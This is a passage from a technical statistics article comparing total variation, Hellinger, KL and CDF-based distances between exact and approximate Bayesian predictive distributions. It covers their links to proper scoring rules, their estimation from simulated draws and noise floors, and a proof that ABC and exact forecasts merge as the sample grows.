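The shift is the worse error in every row that compares CDFs, and the extra spread is worse in every row that compares densities. The rankings differ because the shift moves all its misplaced probability to the right, while the extra spread moves half left and half right, so the extra spread's largest CDF gap is only half its TV. Squaring the gaps lowers the extra spread's error further relative to the shift's, because $0.044^2+0.044^2$ is 0.0039 while $0.080^2$ is 0.0064. The extra spread also moves its misplaced probability a shorter distance, averaging 1.8 units compared with 2.5 for the shift (the area metric divided by TV).

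TV and $H$ agree here partly because of the size of the shift. If the shift is 0.25 instead of 0.2, its TV rises to 0.099 and its $H$ to 0.088. The spread error has a TV of 0.088 and an $H$ of 0.091, so the shift is now the worse error by TV, but the spread is still worse by $H$ because $H$ gives more weight to the tails.

### Matching the measure to the use

TV is the natural choice for the probability of an event, because it bounds the error for every event, not just those chosen in advance. A forecaster who needs only the probabilities of falling below a threshold can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead.

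$D$ fits quantities where each unit of error has a cost. Let $L(x)$ be such a cost, with slope $L'(x)$. Integration by parts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$\bigl|\mathbb E_PL-\mathbb E_GL\bigr|=\Bigl|\int L'(x)\bigl(F_P(x)-F_G(x)\bigr)dx\Bigr|\le\Bigl(\int L'(x)^2dx\Bigr)^{1/2}\sqrt D .$$

Suppose the outcome is a return in per cent, and a contract pays €10,000 for each percentage point above zero, up to four points.

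| Approximation | Actual error in expected payout | Limit from $D$ | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | €1,080 | €2,120 | €3,190 |
| Over-dispersed | €800 | €1,430 | €3,520 |

The limit from TV is looser because it also covers contracts that jump between nothing and €40,000, which this contract cannot do. The TV limit also ranks the two approximations in the wrong order. For a cost that rises without a cap, $\int L'^2dx$ is infinite and $D$ gives no limit, but the area metric still does. Gibbs and Su point out that the area metric equals the largest possible error in the mean of any function whose slope never exceeds 1.

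$H$ suits rare events, as does KL if the main danger is that $G$ gives them too little probability. If $G$ gives 1% to an event that $P$ excludes, KL rises by only 0.010, but if $P$ gives 1% to an event that $G$ excludes, KL is infinite. $H$ is 0.071 in both cases. An insurer who must not overlook a possible catastrophe might well want KL's asymmetry, but $H$ is easier to use for a researcher who wants a curve that can be plotted for heavy-tailed models. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017), a machine-learning paper, criticises KL for being insensitive to distance and recommends $D$, which it calls the Cramer distance.

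### Which measures match a proper scoring rule

$D$ is the expected extra penalty for issuing $G$ under the CRPS, and KL is the expected extra penalty under the log score. Neither TV nor $H$ is the expected extra penalty under any proper scoring rule.

Write $Q$ for the distribution that outcomes really follow, and suppose that a distance $d(A,Q)$ is the extra penalty for issuing a forecast $A$. For two forecasts $A$ and $B$, the unavoidable part of the penalty cancels, and $d(A,Q)-d(B,Q)$ is the difference between two expected scores. An expected score is an average over outcomes, with the probabilities under $Q$ as weights, so this difference must be linear in those probabilities. For $D$ it is:

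$$(F_A-F_Q)^2-(F_B-F_Q)^2=F_A^2-F_B^2-2F_Q(F_A-F_B).$$

Suppose two approximate distributions give a yes-or-no event probabilities $a$ and $b$, and the exact distribution gives it probability $q$. The difference between their total variation distances from the exact distribution is $|a-q|-|b-q|$, which has kinks at $q=a$ and $q=b$. The corresponding difference in squared Hellinger distance, $H^2$, contains $\sqrt q$ and $\sqrt{1-q}$.

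TV, $H^2$ and KL are all $f$-divergences, which have the form $\int g\,f(p/g)\,dx$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Waghmare and Ziegel state that KL is the only $f$-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule, and they credit the result to Csiszar (1991), *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*. Csiszar asked which rules for choosing a solution under linear constraints are logically consistent. One additional postulate restricts the possible distances to $f$-divergences, and another restricts them to Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The extra penalty under a proper scoring rule has this form.

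Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, proved that KL, up to a constant factor, is the only divergence in both families for any finite number of outcomes. Their results also show that, with three or more outcomes, no increasing function of TV or $H$, such as its square, is the divergence of a proper score. With two outcomes, such a transformation can work, since $\mathrm{TV}^2=(p-q)^2$ is half the divergence of the Brier score, which is proper.

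Few measures other than $D$ and its relatives both match a proper score and are symmetric in $P$ and $G$. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, the extra penalty is symmetric only for kernel scores, a family that generalises the CRPS by replacing $|x-y|$ with other measures of dissimilarity. The squared density difference is also symmetric, but the theorem does not cover it because it is undefined for forecasts that put all their probability on a single value.

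### Ranking forecasts against observations

The mismatch causes trouble when someone ranks forecasts by their distance from data. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues studied this for climate models, after the physicist Tim Palmer had proposed the Hellinger distance for the purpose. With $k$ observations from $Q$, let $\hat Q_k$ be the distribution that gives each observation probability $1/k$. They call a distance $k$-proper if no forecast $F$ is closer to $\hat Q_k$ on average than the true distribution is:

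$$\mathbb E\,d(Q,\hat Q_k)\le\mathbb E\,d(F,\hat Q_k)\quad\text{for every }F.$$

They prove that every distance derived from a proper scoring rule has this property for every $k$. For $D$ one can see it directly, because

$$\mathbb E\,D(F,\hat Q_k)=D(F,Q)+\frac1k\int F_Q(x)\bigl(1-F_Q(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

Sampling adds the same amount for every forecast, so the ranking is right on average.

The Hellinger distance is not $k$-proper. In an example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, an event has probability 0.25 and a rival forecast gives it 0.10. With a single observation, the average Hellinger distance from the data is 0.451 for the true forecast and 0.377 for the rival. They report that the rival also had the smaller average distance in simulations with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations. Summing over the binomial probabilities confirms this for two observations (0.319 for the true forecast, 0.301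 for the rival) but not for the larger numbers. The true forecast has the smaller average distance with five observations (0.163 against 0.204) and with ten (0.102 against 0.151).

The problem persists in larger samples when the event is rarer. If the true probability is 0.02 and there are ten observations, the average $H$ between the forecast and the observed frequencies is 0.107 for the true forecast and 0.043 for a forecast that calls the event impossible. Most samples of ten contain no such event, so they match the wrong forecast perfectly. The sensitivity near zero that makes $H$ attractive for rare events puts the true forecast at a disadvantage here.

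Other distances fail in similar ways. For one observation from a uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, the true forecast has an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of ¾ from the data, but a forecast that puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1 has a distance of only ½. For the area metric, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that forecasts concentrated on a few points could score better than the true distribution with as many as 25 observations. Fitting a model by minimising the area metric against samples can also lead to the wrong distribution, according to *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*. TV and $H$ cannot rank continuous forecasts, because both equal 1 between any density and a finite set of points. Users then have to group the outcomes into bins, so the ranking depends on the bins.

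These examples are not an objection to measuring the distance from $G$ to a known $P$. The true forecast does worse in them because $\hat Q_k$ differs from $Q$, so even the truth has a positive distance from the data, and a wrong forecast can have a smaller one. When $P$ itself is the reference, all of these distances are zero for $G=P$ and positive for any other $G$. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also say that concerns about improper distances depend on the task and may not apply to testing. The objection does apply if $P$ is available only as a small set of simulated values and the forecaster treats those values as the distribution.

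## Computing the measures from simulated draws

The distances in the running example are easy to calculate because both predictives are normal. With a realistic model, a forecaster usually has only simulated parameter values and has to estimate the distances from them:

1. Draw $m$ parameter values from the exact posterior, usually by MCMC, and $m$ from the substitute.
2. Turn each set of values into an estimated predictive density or CDF.
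3. Evaluate both estimates on the same grid of outcomes.
4. Integrate numerically, for example by adding up the squared CDF gaps and multiplying by the grid spacing.
5. Repeat the calculation for two independent runs of the exact method, to see how large a distance simulation error produces on its own.

### Estimating a predictive

If the model has a formula for the forecast given $\theta$, the forecaster can average that formula over the draws:

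$$\hat p_m(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p(x\mid\theta_i,y),\qquad \hat F_m(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F(x\mid\theta_i,y).$$

Krüger and colleagues call this the mixture-of-parameters estimate. In the running example, it is the average of $m$ normal densities, each with variance 0.9 and centred on one of the drawn means. Each draw must also include any hidden quantities, such as volatility.

Some models can only be simulated, which is often why people use ABC. The forecaster then simulates one outcome $x_i$ from each $\theta_i$. The empirical CDF at $x$ is the share of these outcomes at or below $x$. The forecaster can estimate the density with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each outcome with a narrow density centered on it, usually a normal with standard deviation $h$ (the bandwidth), and averages these densities.

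Simulating outcomes adds randomness that the mixture of parameters avoids. Krüger and colleagues prove that, for any number of draws, the expected $D$ from the exact predictive is no larger for the mixture of parameters than for the empirical CDF.

### The grid

How far the grid must extend into the tails depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster compares $N(0,1)$ with the over-dispersed $N(0,1.2^2)$ on a grid from −3 to 3. The calculation misses 22% of $H^2$, even though the two densities integrate to 0.997 and 0.988 over the grid. It is safer to widen the grid until the distances stop changing, then halve the spacing and check again.

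Numerical integration itself rarely causes problems. Krüger and colleagues compared it with an exact formula for the CRPS of a mixture of normals in 2,368 cases with 20,000 or 40,000 draws. The results differed by at most $6.3\times10^{-7}$. With 40,000 draws, numerical integration took less than 1.5 seconds and the exact formula took about two minutes.

Computing $D$ between two empirical CDFs does not require a grid. The difference between them is constant from each simulated value to the next, so multiplying each squared difference by the length of its interval and summing the products gives $D$ exactly.

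### More draws, same data

Krüger and colleagues ask whether an estimate approaches the exact predictive as $m$ grows while the sample size $T$ stays fixed. This question concerns only the simulation, not whether $G$ approaches $P$ as $T$ grows. They call an estimate $\hat F_m$ consistent relative to a scoring rule if the expected extra penalty for issuing $\hat F_m$ when outcomes follow $P$ goes to zero with probability 1 as $m$ grows. This penalty is $D$ for the CRPS and the KL divergence for the log score.

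For the CRPS, the mixture of parameters and the empirical CDF are both consistent under weak conditions. The chain must be stationary and ergodic (roughly, its long-run averages converge to their values under the posterior), and $P$ must have a finite mean. A CDF lies between 0 and 1, so an error at one point can add only a limited amount to $D$.

The log score requires stronger conditions, because an estimate that is far too low somewhere in the tails can by itself make the KL divergence large. For the mixture of parameters, the proof by Krüger and colleagues also requires $P$ to lie on a bounded interval, with a continuous density that is positive throughout, and continuous conditional densities. They believe weaker conditions would be enough. The kernel estimate needs further conditions on the kernel, the bandwidth and the dependence between draws, and these are hard to check in practice.

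TV and $H$ are closer to the CRPS in this respect, at least for the mixture of parameters, because their convergence does not require a bounded interval. At each $x$, the average of the conditional densities converges to $p(x)$. Where this average is below $p(x)$, the shortfall is at most $p(x)$, so the total shortfall, which is the TV, goes to zero by dominated convergence.

Krüger and colleagues also tested the estimates on a known exact predictive, a Student $t$ distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. They generated correlated draws to imitate MCMC and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. By the median $D$, the mixture of parameters did better with 150 draws than the kernel estimate did with 20,000. By the KL divergence, 50 draws were enough. Another common shortcut, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the draws, had a persistent error because the exact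 predictive was not normal.

They found the same pattern in forecasts of quarterly US economic growth from 1996 to 2014, where the exact predictive distribution was unknown. They ran 16 separate chains for each forecast, and the average scores of the mixture of parameters varied least from chain to chain.

### Why total variation needs densities

The TV between an empirical distribution and a continuous one is always 1, even with a billion draws. The event "the outcome is one of the $m$ simulated values" has probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under the continuous one. $H$ is therefore also 1, and the overlap is 0. The empirical distributions of two sets of draws from the same continuous distribution also have a TV of 1, since the sets almost surely share no values.

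$D$ doesn't have this problem, because it compares only the probabilities of falling at or below each point, and those do converge. The forecaster has to estimate densities or group the outcomes into bins to compute TV, $H$ and the overlap.

### The noise floor

An estimated distance is positive even when $P$ and $G$ are identical, because two sets of random draws never match perfectly. This value is the noise floor. For $D$ it is the same sampling term as in the ranking of forecasts against observations, with $m$ independent draws in place of the $k$ observations:

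$$\mathbb E\,D(P,\hat F_m)=\frac1m\int F_P(x)\bigl(1-F_P(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

For $N(0,1)$ the integral is 0.564, which equals the unavoidable CRPS penalty given earlier. With 500 draws the floor is 0.0011, about a fifth of the true $D$ for the over-dispersed predictive. If both CDFs are empirical, it is 0.0023.

For TV, suppose someone sorts 500 draws from each side into $b$ bins that are equally likely under $P$. If the distributions are identical, the difference between the two observed shares in a bin has standard deviation $\sqrt{2(b-1)/(b^2m)}$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Adding over the bins and halving gives

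$$\mathbb E\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{b-1}{\pi m}} ,$$

which is 0.110 for 20 bins and 500 draws a side. That is more than the true TV of either approximation in the running example. Fewer bins would lower the floor but could hide real differences.

The mixture of parameters has a much lower floor. The variance of an empirical CDF comes partly from the draws of $\theta$ and partly from simulating outcomes given $\theta$. Averaging the formula for the CDF given $\theta$ over the draws removes the second part. In the running example, this reduces the integral from 0.564 to 0.029, the same reduction as using 19 times as many draws. The gain is this large because $\theta$ accounts for only a tenth of the variance of the next observation, and it would be smaller in a model with more parameter uncertainty and less noise.

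| 500 independent draws a side | $D$ | TV | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with simulated outcomes (20 bins for TV and $H$) | 0.0023 | 0.110 | 0.10 |
| Floor with mixtures of parameters | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| True distance, shifted predictive | 0.0113 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| True distance, over-dispersed predictive | 0.0051 | 0.088 | 0.091 |

For $D$, the floor adds to the true distance, so one can subtract it. In the formula with average distances, the average over all pairs within one sample includes each draw paired with itself, at distance zero. If the draws are independent, one can instead leave these pairs out, which removes the floor on average, though the estimate can then be slightly negative.

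For TV, subtracting the floor overcorrects. With 20 bins and 500 draws from each distribution, the estimated TV for the shifted predictive averages 0.136. Subtracting the floor of 0.110 would leave 0.026, about a third of the true 0.080. The estimate is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared true value and the squared floor, here $\sqrt{0.080^2+0.110^2}=0.136$. This is only a rule of thumb, so it is better to make the floor small than to correct for it.

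### Measuring the floor and choosing the number of draws

The formulas above assume independent draws and a known $P$. In practice, the simplest approach is to run the exact method twice with different random seeds and compute all the measures between the two runs, using the same $m$, estimator and grid as in the real comparison. Repeating this a few times helps because a single pair of runs gives noisy values.

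Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, used this check on software for running language models, where the computed probabilities vary slightly between runs. They compared each set-up with an independent copy of itself and called the result the self-noise floor. As they averaged over more repeated queries, the estimated TV between two set-ups with the same underlying code kept falling along with the floor, while the estimate for two that really differed levelled off at a positive value.

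Running the approximate method twice is also worthwhile, because $G$ can be noisier than $P$. In the running example, the over-dispersed posterior has more than five times the variance of the exact one, and the mixture-of-parameters floor for $D$ rises from $0.029/m$ to $0.142/m$.

A pilot run then gives the number of draws. The floors for TV and $H$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so if the pilot used $m_0$ draws and had a floor $f_0$, a floor of $f$ needs about

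$$m=m_0\,(f_0/f)^2$$

draws. For $D$ the floor shrinks like $1/m$ and the exponent is 1. A TV floor of 0.001 takes about 23,000 draws a side with mixtures of parameters in the running example, but six million with 20 bins.

How low the floor should be depends on the smallest distance that matters. By the triangle rule, a floor one third the size of the true TV inflates the estimate by only about 5%. For $D$, the floor inflates the estimate by the full ratio of floor to distance, so a floor one tenth the size of the true $D$ is a more sensible target. These targets become harder to meet if $G$ approaches $P$ as $T$ grows, because the true distances shrink while the floor stays the same.

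### Kernel bandwidth

Besides being noisy, a kernel density estimate is too wide on average, because the kernel spreads out each simulated outcome. With a normal kernel, the expected estimate of $N(0,1)$ is $N(0,1+h^2)$. A common rule, which Krüger and colleagues also used, sets $h$ to about $1.06\,\hat\sigma\,m^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ draws. For 500 draws, this gives $h=0.31$, and smoothing alone produces a TV of 0.022 from the true density. With 20,000 draws the TV is still 0.005, because this error shrinks only in proportion to $m^{-2/5}$.

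A narrower kernel reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Even at $h=0.31$, the TV between two kernel estimates, each from 500 draws, averages about 0.05 when the distributions are identical. This error is smaller than with 20 bins but much larger than with the mixture of parameters. Krüger and colleagues tried other rules for the bandwidth, including cross-validation, and got slightly worse results.

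Combining a kernel estimate of $G$ with a mixture of parameters for $P$ is a bad idea because the smoothing widens only $G$, which looks like the excess width that ABC tends to produce. If both estimates use the same bandwidth, smoothing tends to reduce the distance instead. For the shifted predictive, using $h=0.31$ for both estimates lowers TV from 0.080 to 0.076, apart from noise.

### Correlated draws

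MCMC draws are correlated, so $m$ of them contain less information than $m$ independent draws. Suppose successive values of $\theta$ in the running example's chain have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls geometrically with lag. The floor for $D$ then changes as follows.

| Estimate of $P$ | Independent draws | Correlated draws | Correlated, keeping every tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical CDF | $0.56/m$ | $1.08/m$ | $5.9/m$ |
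| Mixture of parameters | $0.03/m$ | $0.54/m$ | $0.59/m$ |

Here $m$ is the length of the chain before any values are discarded. Correlation raises the floor much more for the mixture of parameters than for the simulated outcomes, because all the mixture's noise comes from $\theta$, while each simulated outcome adds fresh noise that dilutes the correlation. The mixture's floor is still lower, but by a factor of 2 instead of 19.

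The last column concerns thinning, which means keeping only every tenth draw, for example, to reduce the correlation between draws. About a quarter of the applied papers that Krüger and colleagues surveyed report doing this. Thinning discards information, and a lot of it with an empirical CDF, because the discarded outcomes were nearly independent. In Krüger and colleagues' simulations, keeping all 50,000 draws was always better than keeping every tenth, by a modest margin for the mixture of parameters and a large one for the other estimates. They conclude that thinning makes sense only for someone who uses the mixture of parameters and wants a small set of draws to save storage or time.

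### Estimates without a grid

If both densities are available at any point, one can replace the integral with an average over draws from $P$. *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025) starts from

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,G)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\max\Bigl(0,\,1-\frac{g(x)}{p(x)}\Bigr).$$

The quantity being averaged lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt m$. For the shifted predictive it is about $0.104/\sqrt m$, or 0.001 with 10,000 draws.

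A similar average works for the Hellinger distance, but its precision depends on the formula. For the shifted predictive, averaging $1-\sqrt{g/p}$ gives $H^2$ with a standard deviation of 0.100 per draw. Averaging $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{g/p})^2$ has the same mean, provided $G$ puts no probability where $P$ has none, and a standard deviation of 0.007. The true $H^2$ is 0.005, so with 10,000 draws the relative error is about 20% with the first formula and 1.5% with the second. If $p$ and $g$ are themselves estimates, their noise floor adds to this error.

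Estimating TV from simulated outcomes alone is harder. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, cite a result for continuous distributions. For any estimator and any number of draws, some distributions make the expected error in estimating the best classifier's error rate arbitrarily close to ¼. This corresponds to an error of ½ in TV, so in the worst case no estimator beats always answering 0.5. Useful guarantees need assumptions about the densities.

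One such assumption is the number of times the densities cross. Komaba and colleagues prove that their overlap estimate, which needs no bandwidth, converges to the true overlap if the number of cuts equals the number of crossings. When the two distributions are identical, the true TV is zero, but sampling noise makes the estimated TV average about 0.08 with two cuts and 500 draws from each distribution. The exact distribution of the estimate in this case does not depend on $P$, because every ordering of the pooled draws is equally likely.

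Another possible assumption is that the densities are smooth. Krishnamurthy, Kandasamy and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Rényi Divergence and Friends*, correct a simple density-based estimate and get an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ if both densities have a smoothness of at least $d/4$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives. Their results cover the squared density difference and the Tsallis divergence, which at order ½ is exactly $2H^2$, but not TV. *Ensemble Estimation of Information Divergence* (2016) reaches the same rate for a broader group of divergences but requires smoother densities. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) instead fits a density from an assumed family, such as mixtures of normals, and bounds its Hellinger error even when the true density lies outside the family.

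A third approach is to train a classifier to tell draws from $P$ and $G$ apart. As in the earlier guessing game, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, so if a classifier has error rate $R$, TV is at least $1-2R$. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this approach to check synthetic data in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*. For two normal distributions, they prove that $1-2R$ converges to the true TV, with an error bound that is larger when the distributions are closer together. $R$ has to be measured on draws that were not used in training. Even with the best classifier, it takes about 625 such draws for the TV estimate for the shifted predictive to reach twice its standard error.

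### Discrete outcomes

For counts and categories, the mixture is the model's probability of each value, such as a Poisson probability, averaged over the parameter draws, and sums replace the integrals. Simulated outcomes also work for TV and $H$ here, because the share of draws at each value directly estimates its probability.

Sampling noise still makes the estimated TV positive on average, even when the two distributions are identical. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves that with $k$ possible values and $n$ draws, the expected sum of absolute errors in the shares is at most $\sqrt{k/n}$. TV is half that sum, so for 20 values and 500 draws its expected value is at most 0.1, and it is 0.078 if the values are equally likely. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) applies the same bound to each of the two samples being compared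 and adds the results. For two sets of 500 counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the average TV is about 0.08.

Plugging in the observed shares to estimate total variation over $S$ categories gives a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{S/n}$. Jiao and colleagues show that the best possible estimator does about as well with $n$ draws as this simple method does with $n\ln n$. It replaces the absolute value with a polynomial near the kink, where the two probabilities are equal. For the Hellinger distance, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) corrects the estimate near zero, where the square root is steep. With a few dozen possible counts and fast simulation, it is probably simpler to increase $m$.

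### Several dimensions

A forecast for the next ten days is a distribution in ten dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need $10^{20}$ points, and kernel estimates quickly get worse as dimensions are added. Averages over draws still work if the joint densities are available. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (2016) estimates $P(B^*)-G(B^*)$, the difference in probability on the event $B^*$ where the two distributions disagree most, by drawing from each distribution and counting how often the draws fall in $B^*$. With a million draws from each, the error is below 0.004 with high probability, in any number of dimensions.

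A joint forecast over time is a chain of conditional forecasts, each given the values before it. Price and colleagues study how to estimate TV for such chains. If the conditional probabilities are available exactly, estimating TV with error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ queries for a chain of $n$ steps. If one can only sample from the conditionals, their method needs about $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the largest number of possible values at a step. For ten steps with 100 values each, that is about a thousand times as many.

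Counting whole outcomes without using their probabilities works even worse. *Efficient approximation of experimental Gaussian boson sampling* (2021) compares a quantum-optics experiment with imitations that need less computation, using strings of detector clicks. With 14 detectors, which give 16,384 possible strings, the difference between two estimated TVs was still far from converged after 10 million samples. The estimates converged most slowly for the closest samplers.

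In several dimensions, the average-distance formula for $D$ uses the Euclidean distance between two points in place of $|x-y|$. The resulting measure is half the energy distance and needs only simulated outcomes. Krüger and colleagues note that the empirical distribution remains consistent for the corresponding score under weak conditions. For a model that can only be simulated, this extended version of $D$ is the easiest joint measure to compute, but like $D$ in one dimension, it is insensitive to errors in the tails.

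## Why the two predictives converge as the sample grows

A distance computed from simulated draws measures the gap between two forecasts at only one sample size, so we need a theorem to show that the forecasts merge, with TV going to zero as $T$ grows.

### Merging of opinions

The idea comes from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who in 1962 considered two people with different priors watching the same stream of data. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Merging of Opinions* set out their result. If the first person gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the second, then the second person is certain that their forecasts will merge. Without this condition, the forecasts may never merge. For example, if the true value of $\theta$ is 1, someone whose prior rules out positive values will never come to agree with someone whose prior allows them.

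The forecasts in this theorem cover all future observations, which is more demanding than forecasting only the next one. In the running example, with noise variance 0.9, suppose one person's prior for the mean is $N(0,0.9)$ and the other's is $N(2,0.9)$.

| Observations | TV, next observation | TV, entire future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.544 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.080 | 0.261 |
| 99 | 0.008 | 0.084 |
| 999 | 0.0008 | 0.027 |

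The last column is also the TV between the two posteriors, because an endless series of future observations would reveal $\theta$ exactly.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, connected merging with Bayesian consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates around the true parameter value as the sample grows. They gave reasons why a Bayesian, for whom probability is personal, should care about a property defined through a "true" value. One reason is that consistency has a subjective equivalent, agreement between people who start from different priors. They also showed that consistency can fail in problems with infinitely many unknowns, even with a standard choice such as the Dirichlet prior.

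Frazier and colleagues apply the idea to two forecasters who share a prior. One conditions on all the data, and the other uses ABC and conditions only on summaries. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this case because it requires both forecasters to condition on all the data they have seen.

Merging over the entire future can fail here. Suppose the ABC user in the running example keeps only the median of the observations and sets the tolerance to nearly zero. In large samples the resulting posterior is roughly normal around the median, with 57% more variance than the exact posterior has around the mean. The TV between two such posteriors is at least 0.109 however large $T$ is. But both posteriors keep narrowing, so the forecasts of the next observation merge. With 900 observations the median and the mean typically differ by about 0.024, which gives a TV of about 0.01 between the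 predictives. Frazier and colleagues prove merging in this weaker sense, for the next observation.

Merging in TV is also called strong merging. A weaker kind requires only that, for every bounded continuous function of the outcome, the difference between its expected values under the two forecasts goes to zero. The integrated squared CDF difference $D$ can detect this weaker kind where TV cannot. In the rounded normal example, $D$ goes to zero if the rounding becomes finer as $T$ grows, while TV stays at 1.

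### The merging theorem and its conditions

Write $\theta_0$ for the true parameter value. A posterior is consistent if, for every fixed distance $r>0$, the probability it gives to values of $\theta$ further than $r$ from $\theta_0$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Theorem 1 of Frazier and colleagues assumes that

- the data come from the model, with a unique $\theta_0$;
- the likelihood is always positive and finite;
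- the exact posterior and the ABC posterior are both consistent.

The conclusion is that $\mathrm{TV}(P,G)\to0$ as $T$ grows and the ABC tolerance shrinks to zero.

Consistency of the ABC posterior is the assumption that takes work to check. The summaries must converge to a limit $b(\theta)$ as $T$ grows, different parameter values must have different limits, and the prior must give positive density to $\theta_0$. Frazier and colleagues check consistency for a model of counts in which each unit survives to the next period with probability $\rho$ and a Poisson number of new units arrives, with mean $\lambda$. Their summaries are the sample mean and the first three autocovariances. Their appendix gives the limits as $\lambda/(1-\rho)$, $\rho$, $\rho^2$ and $\rho^3$, but the last three are the limits of autocorrelations. The autocovariances converge to $\rho^k\lambda/(1-\rho)$ for lags $k=1,2,3$.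 Their conclusion still holds if $\lambda>0$, because dividing the limit of the first autocovariance by the limit of the mean gives $\rho$, and $\lambda$ then follows from the mean.

Consistency requires the tolerance to shrink, though it can do so at any speed. If the ABC user in the running example keeps the tolerance at 1.15, the value that gave the over-dispersed forecast, the posterior approaches a uniform distribution over an interval of width 2.3 as the sample grows, and TV rises from 0.088 to about 0.10.

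### The proof

The proof compares each predictive with the true one and then joins the two comparisons. Let $F$ be the forecast the model gives at $\theta_0$, and $P_\theta$ the forecast it gives at $\theta$, both conditional on the data so far. The exact predictive $P$ is the average of the $P_\theta$ over the posterior, and its squared Hellinger distance from $F$ is at most the average of theirs:

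$$H^2(F,P)\le\int H^2(F,P_\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta .$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because $H^2$ is 1 minus the integral of $\sqrt{f\,p_\theta}$, where $f$ and $p_\theta$ are the densities of $F$ and $P_\theta$, and the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots.

Now pick a small $\epsilon$ and split the parameter values into two groups. The near ones have $H(F,P_\theta)\le\epsilon/2$. The far ones, forming a set $V_\epsilon$, have a larger distance, though it cannot exceed 1. So

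$$H^2(F,P)\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}+\Pi(V_\epsilon\mid y),$$

where $\Pi(V_\epsilon\mid y)$ is the posterior probability of the far group. Consistency makes that probability vanish, which leaves $H(F,P)$ at no more than about $\epsilon/2$. The ABC posterior is consistent too, so the same argument bounds $H(F,G)$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$H(P,G)\le H(F,P)+H(F,G)\le\epsilon+\text{a term that vanishes.}$$

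Since $\epsilon$ was arbitrary, $H(P,G)$ goes to zero, and TV follows because it never exceeds $\sqrt2\,H$.

The printed proof applies Jensen's inequality to $H$, which is invalid because $H$ is not convex. For example, suppose $F$ gives an event probability 0, and we average two forecasts that give it probabilities 0 and 0.02. The average forecast is at distance $H=0.071$ from $F$, but the average of the two forecasts' distances is only 0.050. Using $H^2$ instead, as above, fixes the step without weakening the conclusion.

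The argument proves convergence but gives only a loose bound on the distance. In the running example with $\theta_0=0$, the averages over the two posteriors bound $H(F,P)$ by 0.12 and, for the over-dispersed forecast, $H(F,G)$ by 0.26. Together they bound $H(P,G)$ by 0.38, but its actual value is 0.091.

### Continuity and the kind of convergence

One step in this proof needs an assumption that Frazier and colleagues do not list. Consistency means that the posterior probability of parameter values far from $\theta_0$ goes to zero, but the proof needs this for values whose *forecasts* are far from $F$. For the first to imply the second, forecasts must vary continuously with $\theta$, and this continuity must not weaken as the sample grows. The running example meets this condition, since $H^2(F,P_\theta)\le(\theta-\theta_0)^2/7.2$ at every $T$.

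The two predictives can fail to converge when the model has a trend. Let $y_t=\theta t$ plus noise of variance 0.9, and suppose an ABC user summarises the data by the least-squares slope, with a tolerance of $1/\sqrt T$. The ABC posterior for $\theta$ has a standard deviation of about $0.58/\sqrt T$, so it is consistent, as is the exact posterior. But the forecast for time $T+1$ multiplies $\theta$ by $T+1$, so the uncertainty about $\theta$ adds a spread of about $0.58\sqrt T$. At $T=100$ the approximate predictive has a standard deviation of 5.9 and the exact one 0.96. TV goes to 1 as $T$ grows, although every assumption in the printed list holds. The predictives would merge if the tolerance shrank faster than $1/T$.

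McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), whose results on a related problem come up below, state the missing condition explicitly. With $f_\theta$ for the forecast density and $\theta^\star$ for the value on which the posterior settles, they require

$$\int\bigl(\sqrt{f_\theta}-\sqrt{f_{\theta^\star}}\bigr)^2dx\le M\,d(\theta,\theta^\star)^2$$

for all $\theta$ near $\theta^\star$, where $d$ measures distance between parameter values and the constant $M$ does not depend on the data. Regular models for independent observations satisfy it.

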